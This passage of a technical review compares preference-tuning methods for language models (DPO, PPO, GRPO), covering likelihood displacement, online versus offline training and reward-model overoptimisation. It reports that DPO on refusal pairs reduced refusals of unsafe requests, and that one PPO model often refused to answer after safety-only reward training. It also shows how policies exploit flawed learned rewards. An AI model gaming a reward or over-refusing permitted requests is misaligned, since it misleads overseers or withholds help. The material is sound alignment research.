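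Suppose each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $-1-(-2)=1$, towards "Yes".

| Token | Vector | Probability before | Probability after $h$ moves by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 0.80 | 0.128 |
| Never (rejected) | −2 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.10 | 0.870 |

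The odds of "No" against "Never" have risen from 8 to 59, as the loss demands, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

### The single-token experiments

Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real language models. Their prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement, and the answer was one token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 DPO steps on a single prompt with a single pair of tokens. They did this for ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

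| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Largest fall in preferred token | Notable gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", variants of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "Yes", "Yeah", variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
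| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "sure" |

These figures are the largest falls between any two points in training, so they sometimes make the effect look more lasting than it was. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.87 in the first five steps, and after 100 steps it was still 0.18 above where it started. The shift to opposite meanings also happened mostly early in training. When the same model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" gained 0.40 by the fifth step, but by step 25 the largest gain was for lowercase "no" with a leading space.

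The experiments still show that some proposed causes are not necessary. Earlier papers had blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples, responses with many tokens, and the supervised phase. Here a single prompt with one-token responses was enough to cause displacement. Preferred tokens also lost probability in models that skipped the supervised phase, although of these only Gemma-2B shifted towards unrelated or opposite answers. IPO, the variant with a squared loss, also caused displacement, but usually less.

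### Predicting which pairs cause it

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden states. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, and a higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation treats hidden states as free parameters and steps as infinitely small. It gives a weight for each pair of token positions, and the score sets all these weights to one because most turned out positive.

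The score depends on response length. If every hidden state were the same unit vector, a preferred response of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected response of $n_l$ tokens would give a score of $n_w(n_l-n_w)$, which is positive exactly when the rejected response is longer. In the real data, high-scoring pairs also tended to have longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered the data using a version of the score that averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

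To test the score, they trained models on subsets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. On UltraFeedback, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the probability of the preferred responses more, while training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Neither the number of edits separating two responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted displacement.

### When training to refuse reduces refusals

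Displacement matters more when the responses that gain probability are harmful. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model ranked the pairs in which both responses refused or both complied. More than 70% of the pairs were two refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

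| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers both had high CHES scores, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals.

Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores, about 18 out of 370. Training on these raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusals, but not an increase. DPO on pairs that always contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer also avoided the drop in refusals, though it used a learning rate five times lower.

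Razin and colleagues ran the experiment at the highest learning rate at which the loss still improved, which favours large shifts. They don't claim that such failures are universal, and they point out that developers have used DPO successfully for general instruction following.

Later work supports the basic finding. Yang and colleagues found that preferred responses lost probability on test data as well as training data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers on DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. The drop in refusals is less well established because the evidence comes from two fairly small models and a few hundred prompts.

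Researchers disagree more about the cause. In their 2025 work on sampling quality, Kim and colleagues found that an update on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar to the preferred one. With many pairs, updates for one pair affected similar responses in other pairs, and Kim and colleagues suggest this interference as a possible cause of displacement. In Razin and colleagues' theory, other pairs can also make the preferred response's probability fall further. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement can occur without this interference, but interference could still account for much of the displacement in large datasets.

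### When a fall is harmless

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. This is plausible for long answers, which have many acceptable paraphrases. If the probability of each token in a 100-token response falls by 2%, the whole response becomes about 7.5 times less likely, but the model may just be phrasing the same answer differently.

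The optimal policy $\pi^*$ can also give the preferred response less probability than the reference does. Suppose three responses have rewards 3, 1 and 0, the reference is uniform and $\beta=1$. Then $\pi^*$ gives them probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If labellers compared only the second and third, the preferred response in that pair should still fall from 0.33 to 0.11, because the first has a much higher reward. But that comparison contains no information about the first response, so if DPO trained on it alone, any gain for the first response would be luck. To tell whether displacement is harmful, one has to look at what the model writes instead.

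### What the remedies change

Most remedies alter the bracketed term that determines the change in the preferred response's probability. The last column evaluates each formula for the first step from the reference, where $s=0.5$, using the earlier gradients, $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$, and $\beta=0.1$. The DPO-Positive entry instead applies when the preferred response has just fallen below its reference probability.

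| Method | Bracket for the preferred response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$ | −1 |
| DPO plus likelihood term of weight $\alpha$ | $\big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta s}\big)\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$ | 1 at $\alpha=0.1$ |
| DPO-Positive with penalty $\lambda$ | $(1+\lambda)\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$ | 1 at $\lambda=2$ |
| DPO-Shift with factor $f$ | $\lVert g_w\rVert^2-f\,g_w\cdot g_l$ | 0 at $f=0.5$ |
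| Clipping | Same as DPO | −1 |

The likelihood term rewards the model for making preferred responses more probable. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop, but refusals rose less than they did with filtering. DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies its penalty only while the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. DPOP did better than DPO in the MMLU-Pro tests by Gopalan and colleagues, but it is unclear from the scores whether less displacement caused the gain.

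DPO-Shift multiplies the implicit reward of the rejected response by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. Yang and colleagues prove that, when the gradients overlap, one step then leaves the preferred response more likely than a DPO step would. However, the margin between the responses is smaller. In the example, reducing $f$ from 1 to 0.5 stops the preferred response from becoming less likely, but the margin grows by 0.5 instead of 2. Yang and colleagues recommend values of $f$ close to 1 and report better results than DPO on MT-Bench. But at $f=0.9$ the bracket in the example is −0.8, so the preferred response would still become less likely. The normalising constant also no longer cancels from the loss, so the proof that $\pi^*$ minimises it doesn't carry over.

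Clipping borrows from PPO. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal Preference Optimization*, multiply each implicit reward by the ratio between the current policy and a recent copy, clip that ratio, and add a KL penalty. They prove that after $T$ rounds of $K$ steps the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{2(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L^*)}{\eta TK}+K\varepsilon^2G^2,$$

where $\mathcal L_0$ and $\mathcal L^*$ are the initial and lowest losses, $\varepsilon$ is the clipping range and $G$ the largest gradient norm. This is again a guarantee about stationary points, with an error floor that more rounds don't reduce.

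At the reference policy, the new loss has the same gradient as DPO up to a positive factor, so clipping cannot prevent displacement on the first step. The ratio may make displacement worse later. If we differentiate through the ratio, as the printed formula implies, the derivative of the margin with respect to $\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$ at the start of a round is $\beta(1+u)$, where $u$ is the log of the preferred response's probability relative to the reference. This derivative is negative once the preferred response falls below about 37% of its reference probability ($u < -1$), so lowering its probability further reduces the preference loss.

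The experiments don't settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues measured KL divergence, accuracy and margins but not the probability of preferred responses. They used models with at most a billion parameters and 400 training pairs per dataset. For GPT-2 on HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues, the method reduced the average KL per token from 1.125 to 0.871. Its accuracy was higher than DPO's in one table, 0.62 against 0.58, and lower in another, 0.547 against 0.560. Without clipping, the KL rose to about 61, far above DPO's value. Clipping therefore seems to control an instability that the method introduces by multiplying rewards by ratios.

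Other proposals change how training uses preference pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) treats pairs with a weak or ambiguous preference as comparison signals about the underlying objective instead of training on their margins.

### Better convergence, worse model

If a lower DPO loss can come with a worse policy, training until the loss stops falling could be harmful. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by comparing the usual training settings with training until the loss converged. The model wrote the response pairs, and a reward model ranked them. The table shows win rates against versions of GPT-4. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference model, and TGDPO, the paper's own method, weights individual tokens using the implicit rewards from an earlier DPO run.

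| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference tuning | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| DPO, usual settings | 41.7% | 30.4% |
| DPO, to convergence | 30.7% | 17.9% |
| SimPO, usual settings | 39.8% | 28.7% |
| SimPO, to convergence | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| TGDPO, to convergence | 43.9% | 34.3% |

Training DPO to convergence erased the gain on AlpacaEval 2 and left the model worse than before tuning on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues note that the best settings for DPO barely reduce its loss. They didn't measure how much of the damage came from displacement, and overfitting to the labels could have contributed. TGDPO performed well at convergence, which shows that the damage depends on the loss function.

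A proof that gradient descent minimises the DPO loss faster would therefore not mean that it produces a better model. With one label per pair, the loss has no finite minimiser, and this evidence suggests that a faster optimiser would reach the worse policies sooner. Developers get good results from DPO by stopping early, at a point that the convergence theorems don't describe.

### Does policy gradient have the same problem?

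Policy gradient also lowers the probability of responses with below-average rewards, and it does so by changing weights that all responses share. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, looked for displacement in GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt. They had three small models write eight answers to each mathematics question and kept the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they started from the original weights, made one GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers.

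On some questions, training raised the likelihood of correct answers only slightly or lowered it, most often with the model DeepSeek-1.5B. When Deng and colleagues removed the updates from incorrect answers, the likelihood of correct answers rose much more, several times as much on many questions. The incorrect answers behind the smallest gains were often nearly right, or correct but in the wrong format. Under the theory, the likely cause is again that the answers have similar hidden states. When rewards are simply right or wrong and one of eight answers is incorrect, GRPO also gives that answer seven times the weight of each correct one.

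Dropping the incorrect answers altogether lowered average performance by 1.3% for Qwen-Math-1.5B. Deng and colleagues instead reduce the penalty on the tokens that contribute most to lowering the likelihood of correct answers, which improved results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

An exact policy gradient offers some protection that DPO lacks. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct answers. A small enough exact gradient step can't lower that total, although it can lower the probability of one correct answer in favour of others. In the earlier example, DPO reduced the combined probability of "No" and "Never" from 0.90 to 0.13.

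This protection is incomplete because GRPO estimates the gradient from only a handful of answers. *ANCORA* (2026) argues that the penalty concentrates on the few incorrect answers in the sample instead of spreading over all possible ones, and so lowers the probability of correct answers that resemble them. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the theory to models that use tools, and finds that incorrect answers do more damage when the model assigns them low probability. This evidence concerns GRPO, which has no critic. PPO also pushes down responses with negative advantages, so the same mechanism could affect it, but how strongly is an open question.

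## Do PPO-tuned and DPO-tuned models behave differently?

In two large comparisons from 2024, models tuned with PPO mostly scored higher than models tuned with DPO on a fixed dataset. But switching from DPO to PPO changes the loss, the source of the responses and the use of a separate reward model at once, and PPO also has more settings to tune. Experiments that changed fewer of these at a time suggest that most of the gap comes from training on newly generated responses.

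### PPO and DPO on the same preference data

Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on dialogue, safety and programming. For dialogue, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 170,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and scored the results with a reward model that was not used in training. For programming, they tuned a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on two sets of competition problems, APPS and CodeContests. They also tested iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses and a learned reward model or a set of test cases labels them.

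| Method | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory problems | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 0.611 | Not reported | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

On dialogue, iterative DPO closes almost two-thirds of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. GPT-4 compared PPO's and ordinary DPO's responses to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO to ordinary DPO by 45% to 29%, and PPO to iterative DPO by only 38% to 33%.

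The programming results show a much larger gap, but the comparison is less even. PPO trained for 16 epochs and DPO for only one, because one epoch of DPO had already made the model worse. The reward came from running the programs against test cases, so these results don't test how PPO performs with a flawed reward model. For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response when the model wrote no correct program for an APPS problem, so some of the training data still came from outside the model.

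After ordinary DPO on CodeContests, the model often wrote meaningless code. The theory of likelihood displacement, which appeared later that year, may explain this, because displacement can move probability to responses outside the data. This explanation is a guess, since Xu and colleagues did not report the probabilities of the correct programs.

DPO also depended more than PPO on the starting model. On APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO solved 12.8% of problems when it started from a fine-tuned model and 0.24% from the pretrained one. PPO solved 15.1% and 13.8%, respectively. Coverage theory predicts the direction of this result, because a fixed dataset represents the pretrained model's responses poorly, whereas PPO trains on those responses.

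*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader and more even comparison, in which the open 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 was tuned on five preference datasets. DPO trained directly on the preference pairs, while PPO used prompts from the same dataset and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, on which the model scored 56.8 before preference tuning.

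| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The choice of dataset mattered far more, with the average score after DPO ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The coverage theorems and the idea that judging a response is easier than writing one are both consistent with PPO's lead, but neither predicts its size.

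PPO's largest lead over DPO was in programming. Averaged over the five datasets, the programming score was 45.1 before tuning, 43.5 after DPO and 46.4 after PPO, so more than half of the 2.9-point gap came from DPO lowering the score. DPO scored 2.5 points higher on truthfulness, mostly because of the Nectar dataset, where it led by 8 points.

Ivison and colleagues also noticed that PPO-tuned models were far more likely to reason step by step on math problems, which may explain some of their 1.3-point lead in reasoning. The convergence theorems don't apply to this difference, because they represent a response only by its probability and reward.

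### How much depends on PPO's settings?

PPO can do very badly with the wrong settings. Xu and colleagues started from a baseline with a batch size of 64 and added three changes, one after another.

| Version of PPO | Dialogue (reward score) | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| Plus advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% |
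| Plus larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% |
| Plus a moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% |

Even the baseline version of PPO beat iterative DPO on dialogue, but on introductory APPS problems it solved fewer than half as many as the model had solved before tuning. Anyone who tested only this version would have concluded that PPO was much worse than iterative DPO at programming.

Theory explains some of these effects, but only in hindsight. The 2026 bound by Döring and colleagues has an error term that shrinks only with batch size, which is consistent with the benefit of larger batches. The moving reference is an exponential average of the policy's weights, similar to the reference that Huang, Jiang and colleagues update between rounds. Advantage normalisation had the largest effect on APPS, but Su, Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude it from their theorem.

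The KL penalty mattered less than one might expect from the theory. PPO scored 0.705 on dialogue without any penalty, 0.718 at $\beta=0.1$, and 0.629 at $\beta=0.2$. DPO's best score at any $\beta$ was 0.611. In Song and colleagues' theorem, the penalty lets RLHF work with less coverage than DPO needs, yet here PPO kept most of its lead without it. The limited number of updates may have kept the policy near the reference anyway, and Xu and colleagues selected the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data.

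### The same loss with fresh responses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh responses by using the same loss, IPO, for online and offline training. IPO is the variant of DPO with a squared loss. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled a fixed dataset in place of human judges. The offline policies trained directly on these labels. The online policies trained on pairs of responses they wrote during training, which were judged by a smaller preference model trained on the same labels.

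Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and it generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. It did so even though Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths offline but only one configuration online.

They then tested whether coverage explains the gap. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Although it had exactly the same data as the online policy, the new policy did little better than one trained on the original dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, so the responses don't have to come from the very latest policy.

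If the policy could represent the ideal policy and training reached the minimum of the loss, the order of the pairs wouldn't matter. So coverage alone can't explain the gap for these small, 770-million-parameter policies. With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, training on the shuffled pairs came much closer to online training on two of three datasets. This fits the later theory of restricted policies, in which the weighting of the pairs affects the result only if the policy can't match every preference. The disadvantage of the original offline data shrank more slowly as the policies grew.

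Training on better responses didn't close the gap either. When Tang and colleagues trained offline on pairs generated by the final online policies, the result was only slightly better than the starting model. They argue that existing theory fails to predict this, because the tuned policy should improve on the policy that generated the data. That reading is debatable, since with a KL penalty the formula for the optimum guarantees an improvement only over the reference, which was still the weaker starting model. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better.

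The offline policies classified preference pairs better than the online policies but generated worse responses. They ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs in the fixed dataset correctly, while the online policies ranked about half correctly or slightly fewer. None of the policies ranked pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. A policy at the optimum would, because its implicit reward would agree with the preferences, so neither kind of training had come close to the optimum that the convergence theorems describe.

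In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with DPO on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses before training. In online DPO, the current model generated new ones for every update. In semi-online DPO, a copy of the model generated the responses and received the latest weights every few updates.

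For mathematics, a program checked the final answers. The open-ended requests came from real conversations with ChatGPT. A fixed reward model scored the responses to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The table also includes GRPO. GPT-4 models judged the responses on the last two benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
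| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3% |

Using responses generated during training, rather than beforehand, raised DPO's score by 5 points on Math500 and by 30 on AlpacaEval 2. The loss and the source of the labels were the same, so neither can explain the gain. On mathematics, copying the latest weights to the model generating the responses every 100 updates worked as well as copying them after every update, but on open-ended requests, training with the 100-update interval was unstable.

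By comparison, changing the loss on a fixed dataset can matter very little. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, the proposed method won 25.15% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO won 24.60%, both before correction for length. In September 2026, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* still used iterative DPO as the strong baseline for testing a new offline method.

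The theory of coverage improvement, in which a better policy generates more informative pairs, appeared in January 2026, after these experiments. Kim and colleagues observe that earlier theory focused on adding exploration and did not explain the gains from simply switching to the model's own responses. Their account fits the results of Lanchantin and colleagues but not the shuffling test. Under their account, the shuffled dataset should have worked nearly as well as the online run, because it contained all the same informative pairs.

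Training on fresh responses also seems to reduce likelihood displacement. In online DPO on mathematics, the log-probabilities of the preferred responses did not fall substantially, and adding a term to keep them high did not help. Tang and colleagues instead measured the preferred responses in their original fixed dataset. These became less likely in all their runs, but the drop was largest in offline training.

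### Does the loss matter once the responses are fresh?

In the comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO and GRPO differed much less from each other than from offline DPO. The differences between the two on mathematics were within the margin of error. On open-ended requests, online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led by 4 on Arena-Hard, so neither was clearly better. The study's version of GRPO used each response once and did not divide by the standard deviation, which makes it close to an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty.

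A short calculation explains why the two methods can behave so similarly on mathematics. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. Let $g_c$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over correct responses and $g_i$ the average over incorrect ones. The gradient of the success rate is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_c-g_i),$$

because the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over all responses is zero. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO without normalisation follows this direction on average.

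Online DPO pairs a random correct response with a random incorrect one. If the reference is also updated at every step, both implicit rewards are zero when training computes the gradient, so the DPO weight is always 1/2. The average step is then

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,P_{\text{both}}\,(g_c-g_i),$$

where $P_{\text{both}}$ is the chance that the sampled group contains both kinds of response. For any single question, the direction is the same. The methods differ only in how much weight each question gets. With eight responses per question, online DPO weights a question with a 50% success rate about 13 times as heavily as one with a 1% success rate. GRPO weights it about 25 times as heavily.

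So when the responses are freshly sampled, the DPO loss can be little more than another way to weight the policy gradient. This also fits the finding, from the same experiments, that performance barely changed when Lanchantin and colleagues used every pair of correct and incorrect responses instead of one random pair. The extra pairs reduce noise in the gradient but don't change its average direction for each question.

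The calculation does not apply to the iterative DPO that Xu and colleagues tested on programming, which used the base model's samples for many updates and filled gaps with solutions from the dataset. That may be why it did so much worse than PPO.

DPO has no guarantee that a lower loss brings a higher reward, but this did no visible harm in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests. When they used GRPO, they didn't reuse samples, because they knew of no proof that the method's correction for old samples was valid when the advantage is assigned to a whole response.

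*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) includes PPO itself in a comparison of small models. The scores are averages over categories such as mathematics, programming and writing.

| Model | Before tuning | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.94 | 4.69 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.23 | 6.36 |

PPO came first on one model in the table and last on the other. On a third, stronger model, the scores were 7.39 for DPO, 7.37 for PPO and 7.35 for GRPO. These results are only weak evidence that the methods are equivalent, because none of the three changed either model in the table by more than 0.15 points, which is too little to reveal much about how the methods differ.

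### Reward models and prompts

A better reward model can produce surprisingly small gains in PPO. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models of two sizes, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a larger mixture of datasets. They tested each reward model on RewardBench, which measures how often a model ranks pairs of responses correctly, and by using it to pick the best of 16 responses from the untuned model. They then ran PPO with each one.

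| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0% | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0% | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0% | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5% | 61.8 |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score gave the lowest overall average after PPO. Razin and colleagues later found that training can be slow even with an accurate reward model if its scores vary little. This may explain the result, but these tests don't include the variance of the scores. The larger UltraFeedback model raised the overall average by 0.6 points, mostly through higher mathematics scores.

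PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled responses. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, the GSM8K score rose from 46% to 62%. But adding mathematical and programming prompts to the general mixture lowered the overall average. When Ivison and colleagues repeated the mixed-prompt experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9. With ordinary prompts and the smaller reward model, PPO scored 64.9 on that model and DPO scored 64.1.

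A model's performance can depend more on what the reward measures than on the choice of online method. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO on open-ended requests alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When the training data included math problems as well, accuracy rose to 57.3%. Online DPO and GRPO differed by 0.6 points on the same benchmark.

### Overoptimisation

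*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far training can raise a learned reward before the true reward falls. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled the data used to train proxy reward models. As reinforcement learning raised a proxy's score, the gold score rose and then fell.

With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted curve for the gain in gold score is

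$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ change smoothly with the size of the proxy. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b-1$ and returns to zero at $\log d = a/b$. The KL divergence at which the whole gain has disappeared is therefore $e^2\approx7.4$ times the KL divergence at the peak.

The KL-regularised objective accounts for the general shape. Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $\pi_\beta$ the exact optimum for $\hat r$ with penalty $\beta$. As the penalty weakens, the expected true reward changes at the rate

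$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(r,\hat r).$$

Near the reference, this makes the gain in true reward approximately $\rho s\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards and $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward. This matches the early rise with the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward starts to fall when the covariance turns negative, meaning that among the responses the policy still produces, those with higher scores have lower true reward on average.

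Suppose a model writes poor responses 50% of the time, good ones 49.9% of the time, and a third kind 0.1% of the time. The reward model correctly gives poor responses a reward of 0 and good ones a reward of 1, but it gives the third kind 2 when the true reward is 0.

| $\beta$ | KL from reference | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
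| 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 6.66 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

Each row shows the exact optimum for its $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, that optimum is an almost useless model, so an algorithm proven to converge globally would end up there.

Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain in gold reward from adding a KL penalty during training. One would expect this if the penalty acts mainly as early stopping, as it does in the idealised natural-gradient case.

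*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports consistent overoptimisation for DPO, IPO and SLiC (another loss for training directly on preference pairs) in models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Azar and colleagues predicted the problem for DPO in 2023 with their argument about unanimous labels. They designed IPO to fix it, so IPO's overoptimisation needs another explanation, such as errors on responses outside the data.

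Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training on the same scale. Win rates rose and then fell with both, but the online peak was higher. The preference model that labeled the online pairs became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data, which helps explain why win rates eventually fell.

The best point to stop training also depends on the benchmark. As Ivison and colleagues continued PPO training, scores on AlpacaEval kept improving while scores on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of precise instruction following, fell.

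Theorists have more recently studied how much optimisation a dataset can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often took the proxy reward as given, and treats the policy's distance from its starting point and the amount of preference data as separate budgets.

### Safety, length and diversity

Xu and colleagues found a large difference in safety on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness scores in the table are relative to an openly released model, and higher is better.

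| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| DPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| PPO, after fine-tuning on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |

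DPO produced much safer models when its training data matched the model's own responses or contrasted safe and unsafe responses more clearly. Iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but less helpful. When the data was filtered to include only pairs of one safe and one unsafe response, the reward model learned to score responses only on safety, and the PPO-tuned model often refused to answer.

Coverage theory is consistent with the benefit of matching the data to the model. Razin and colleagues found that DPO on pairs in which both responses were refusals made a model refuse less, which suggests why removing pairs with the same safety label could help. That explanation came after the result, and nobody has tested it on this dataset.

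Ivison and colleagues found that PPO scored 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety on average, but almost all of that lead came from Chatbot Arena. Training on that dataset lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the methods differed by at most 0.7 points, and DPO was slightly ahead on average. Ivison and colleagues suspect that volunteers on Chatbot Arena generally prefer more toxic responses. If so, both methods learned this preference from the labels, and DPO learned it more strongly.

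The reward seems to affect response length more than the loss does. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, responses to open-ended requests grew longer during online and semi-online training because the reward model scored longer responses higher. To compensate, they chose checkpoints using a length-adjusted reward. On mathematics, online DPO sometimes made responses extremely short, especially when the reference model stayed fixed, and accuracy fell as well.

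Lanchantin and colleagues also measured the entropy of the next-token distribution, a rough indicator of diversity. Entropy fell sharply on mathematics in both online DPO and GRPO. It appeared stable in offline DPO, but they measured it there on responses written by the starting model, so they could have missed a decline. The fall was smaller on open-ended requests. An entropy bonus did not reliably prevent the collapse.

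In theory, a policy loses diversity when the reference moves with it, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated rounds eventually leave only the responses with the highest reward. This applies to both DPO and policy gradient, so it gives no reason to expect PPO to preserve more diversity than online DPO.

### What developers use

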